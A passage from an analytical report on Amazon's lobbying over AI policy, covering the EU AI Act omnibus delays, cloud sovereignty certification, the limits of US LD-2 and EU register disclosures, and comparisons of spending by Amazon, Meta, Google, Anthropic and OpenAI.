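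Just before that date, the EU amended other parts of the Act through the digital omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

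Two of Amazon's trade associations had lobbied for more time. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wanted a delay of at least 24 months, and CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asked for "more realistic compliance deadlines". The final delay for recruitment and similar uses is 16 months. It is unclear whether Amazon supported Bitkom's figure.

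Amazon did support simplification in general. In December 2025 Sasha Rubel, who leads AWS's public policy on AI, argued that Europe should simplify its rules and align them with other countries' to stay competitive. ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites* reports that Rubel cited a survey done for AWS in which 68% of organisations in the EU did not understand their obligations under the Act. AWS has an interest in that result. Such confusion does make compliance harder, but better guidance might clear it up without any change in the law.

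The omnibus partly meets Amazon's request for central supervision. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It would supervise an AWS recruiting agent that ran on Amazon's Nova, but national authorities would normally supervise the same agent if it ran on Anthropic's Claude. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, which include Amazon's store, whoever made the model. Many AWS customers will still deal with national authorities, so AWS has reason to keep asking for a single contact point in each country. It was still asking for this in its German register entry, updated a month before the omnibus took effect.

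Some of the changes add duties. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards, so it matters to any company offering an image generator. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video must now mark the output as artificial, because their grace period ended on the same date.

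*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces many of the original proposals to industry lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the delay leaves people without the protections the Act promised them. Supporters of the delay can reply that the technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready. That is a good reason to postpone the duties, but it does not explain why systems already on sale before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. AWS could benefit from this exemption if it sold a recruiting agent in Europe before the deadline and did not substantially modify it afterward.

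### Cloud sovereignty

EU proposals on cloud computing also affect Amazon's AI business, because Bedrock runs in AWS's data centres. In Lobbyregister's *Europäisches Zertifizierungsschema für die Cybersicherheit von Cloud-Diensten (EUCS)* (2026), AWS says it wants to remove sovereignty requirements from a planned EU security certificate for cloud services. Earlier drafts would have reserved the highest level for providers based in Europe and protected from foreign laws, so a public body that required that level could not have used AWS or the AI models it hosts. The entry's description contains no argument for the request because it repeats AWS's text about the AI Act, apparently by mistake.

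The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to reduce dependence on suppliers from outside Europe. Amazon's answer to such concerns is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which EU residents operate within Europe. Amazon told the data protection supervisor that this cloud would include all AWS services, including AI. The service gives customers more control over where their data goes, but it would not satisfy a rule that excluded American-owned providers.

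## How much does Amazon spend on lobbying, and how much of it concerns AI?

Amazon spent about $17.73 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025 and up to $9.66 million on lobbying states and cities, according to its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025). Among technology companies, only Meta spent more on federal lobbying. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the money went to AI, because neither US nor EU disclosure rules require companies to report lobbying spending by subject.

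### What an LD-2 report contains

The federal figures come from LD-2 reports, which the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports a single total for its lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the broad areas it lobbied on, such as taxes or trade. Under each area, it names the specific issues and bills, the parts of government it contacted and the lobbyists involved.

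The form has no space for the amount spent on each issue or for the side the company took. Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2025), for example, lists the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, a bill meant to keep a few large suppliers from dominating the Pentagon's AI and cloud contracts. AWS is one of those suppliers, so Amazon may have opposed the bill, but it may also have supported it in the hope of winning work from a rival.

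Companies can also calculate the total in different ways. Method A uses the lobbying law's definitions, which cover only federal lobbying. Method C counts the lobbying costs that a company cannot deduct from its taxable income, including state lobbying and the part of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. (Method B is for tax-exempt organisations.) It is unclear which method Amazon uses. Its annual statement gives state spending separately from the federal total, which suggests method A, but the total could still include some dues.

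Outside lobbying firms file their own reports on what Amazon pays them. Amazon's total should already include those fees, so adding the two would count them twice. Differences in counting may explain why *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* put Amazon's 2025 spending at $17.89 million, $160,000 above the company's own figure.

### Amazon compared with Meta, Google and the AI labs

Amazon's lobbying spending has been steady. It was $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), then $4.59 million in the fourth quarter and $4.38 million in the first quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta spent $26.29 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million.

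| Federal lobbying, $ million | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.38 | less than 5.99 |
| Google | 2.9 | about 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Amazon's exact first-quarter figure comes from the data company Quiver Quantitative (2026), and the other first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta spent the most in the second quarter, so Meta's figure is an upper limit for Amazon's. Google's second-quarter figure is the roughly $6.5 million it spent in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, minus its first-quarter spending. Microsoft spent about $5 million in the same six months.

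Meta also led in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), so Amazon spent less than that. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms. Its count is useful for showing how fast the three companies' spending is growing, but it is not comparable with the totals in the table.

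The AI labs also spend their lobbying money on a narrower range of issues. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amazon's total also covers postal rates and drones. Amazon spent 2.7 times as much as Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, so if all of Anthropic's lobbying concerned AI and less than about 37% of Amazon's did, Anthropic spent more on AI.

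### One quarter's report, entry by entry

Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025. It gives a total of $4.59 million, 22 issue areas and the names of 30 lobbyists on Amazon's staff. Four of the areas mention AI:

- Under consumer safety, Amazon listed "artificial intelligence safety and research and development". It named the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data.
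- Under homeland security, AI appears in a list with cybersecurity, payments security and government procurement.
- Under the computer industry, Amazon named the bill on competition for defence contracts.
- Under government issues, it named the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act.

Two more areas concern chips. The trade entry includes semiconductor manufacturing and export controls, and the education entry includes job training under the CHIPS and Science Act. No entry mentions data centres, but the energy entry covers two issues that matter for building them, the reliability of the power grid and a bill to speed up permits. The remaining fifteen areas range from immigration and taxes to telehealth and online grocery shopping with food benefits.

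One way to estimate Amazon's AI lobbying spending is to divide the total evenly among the 22 areas. Congress.wiki's *Amazon.com Services LLC* uses a similar method to rank the company's issues. The four AI areas would account for about $830,000, and adding chips and energy would bring the count to seven areas and the estimate to $1.46 million. Using the share of lobbyists instead gives $2.6 million, since 17 of the 30 appear under at least one of the four AI areas.

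None of these estimates is reliable. Amazon must list an issue whether its lobbyists raised it once or fifty times. Three people worked on postal rates and seventeen on trade, but the form does not record their hours, and four of them each covered a dozen areas or more. Even within one area, AI shares the entry with subjects such as stolen goods and data breaches. The only firm conclusion is that no more than $4.59 million of Amazon's reported federal lobbying spending went to AI that quarter.

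Searching the reports for "artificial intelligence" also misses some of the most important AI lobbying. In November 2025, AWS officials reportedly told Senate staff in private that they supported the GAIN AI Act, the bill on chip sales to China, but Amazon did not name the act in its report for that quarter. The closest entries are "export controls" and the annual defence bill, to which the Senate had attached the act. The moratorium on state AI laws was part of the 2025 tax and spending bill, which Amazon listed under taxes in its July 2025 report. Amazon had many reasons to lobby on the bill's tax provisions, so the entry does not show whether it also lobbied on the moratorium.

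Estimates for the whole industry have the same weakness, because they depend on a rule for deciding how much of each report to count as AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

### States, trade associations and campaigns

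Amazon's state lobbying matters more for AI now that Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws. The company reported its largest amounts in California ($1.73 million), Washington state ($1.41 million) and New York ($956,000), where the RAISE Act will soon apply to developers of frontier models. These figures also cover every subject, not just AI, and states define lobbying differently. In Illinois, for instance, Amazon had registered lobbyists but no reportable expenses, while in the city of Chicago it reported $302,000.

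Amazon also pays other organisations that lobby. In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*, it named several hundred US groups that received at least $10,000 each from its public policy office that year. They include:

- the technology associations TechNet, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA);
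- INCOMPAS, which lobbied for the moratorium;
- AI Progress, the AI Infrastructure Coalition and the Data Center Coalition, which focus on AI or the buildings that house it;
- the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, which represent companies in many industries;
- the Abundance Institute, the think tank whose Neil Chilson defended the moratorium.

The list gives no amounts, so INCOMPAS may have received $10,000 or $1 million, and nothing shows whether Amazon meant the money for the moratorium or for the association's work on broadband. Amazon also paid Public Knowledge, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaign for consumers and civil liberties. A payment is therefore weak evidence that Amazon agrees with a group on AI. Amazon itself wrote that it "may not agree with all the positions of each organization", though it expects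 its support to help advance policies in its interest.

The list covers only groups based in the United States. In Europe, Amazon belongs to CCIA Europe and Germany's Bitkom, both of which lobbied to delay the AI Act. How much Amazon pays either group is unclear.

Little of Amazon's campaign giving has a visible link to AI. The company made no federal campaign contributions in 2025, so it gave nothing directly that year to federal super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Technology companies and their leaders have put more than $190 million into federal super PACs, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Amazon has a political action committee that can give to federal candidates, but its money comes from employees, shareholders and their spouses.

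In state politics, Amazon gave $375,000 each to the Democratic and Republican governors' associations. The gifts most closely related to AI were $50,000 each to TechNet's California committee, the Georgia Digital Infrastructure PAC and the Virginia Digital Infrastructure PAC. The names of the last two suggest an interest in data centres. Amazon also gave $250 to Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, but several of his colleagues received the same amount, so we can't infer Amazon's view of the act from the gift.

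### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU's Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that lobby EU institutions, has much the same limits as the LD-2. Each company lists the laws it is tracking, but it estimates its own yearly lobbying costs and declares them as a single range covering all subjects. Amazon sells goods, cloud services and AI models in Europe, so its declared costs give only an upper limit on what it spends on AI lobbying there.

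Germany's register is more useful for learning what a company wants, because it includes policy positions that American reports lack. AWS, for example, used it to set out how it wanted countries to enforce the AI Act.

The European Parliament withdrew Amazon's access badges in 2024 because of a dispute over working conditions in the company's warehouses, not because of AI. Losing a badge makes it harder to enter the building and meet members informally, but all 66 meetings that Euronews counted took place after the withdrawal. It is unclear whether Parliament has returned the badges.

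### What watchdogs say the money buys

Campaign groups think the spending has a large effect. Issue One, which works to reduce the role of money in politics, counted $20 million of federal lobbying by eleven technology companies and their associations in the first quarter of 2026. It accused the industry of running an operation to "kill safeguards, stall accountability, and rewrite legislation". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

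Steinhauser's claim is too strong. POGO itself noted that some of the companies favour more oversight. Anthropic, whose chief executive opposed the moratorium, has outspent OpenAI this year. Amazon reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have restricted chipmakers.

Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a more careful argument in an interview reported by تافي (2026) in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تنفق ملايين الدولارات على «جماعات الضغط»*. She said the industry had failed to get Congress to block state laws but had otherwise done well, and that the government preferred loose guidance over enforceable rules as a direct result of lobbying. The disclosures are consistent with her account, since they show that companies paid people to contact the White House and Congress while the government was choosing the looser approach. But the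 Trump administration openly wanted light federal rules and might have chosen them without any lobbying, which would fit the disclosures equally well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence of officials changing their minds, which LD-2 reports don't contain.

The size of a company's budget is also a poor guide to whether it gets its way. Nvidia, which spent $4.9 million in 2025, benefited from the return of advanced chip sales to China, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gave as an example of big spenders being "rewarded". Amazon spent more than three times as much, yet Congress dropped the chip bill that AWS had reportedly supported. Nvidia may well have spent a larger share of its budget on the fight over chip sales, but the reports do not show how much either company spent on it.
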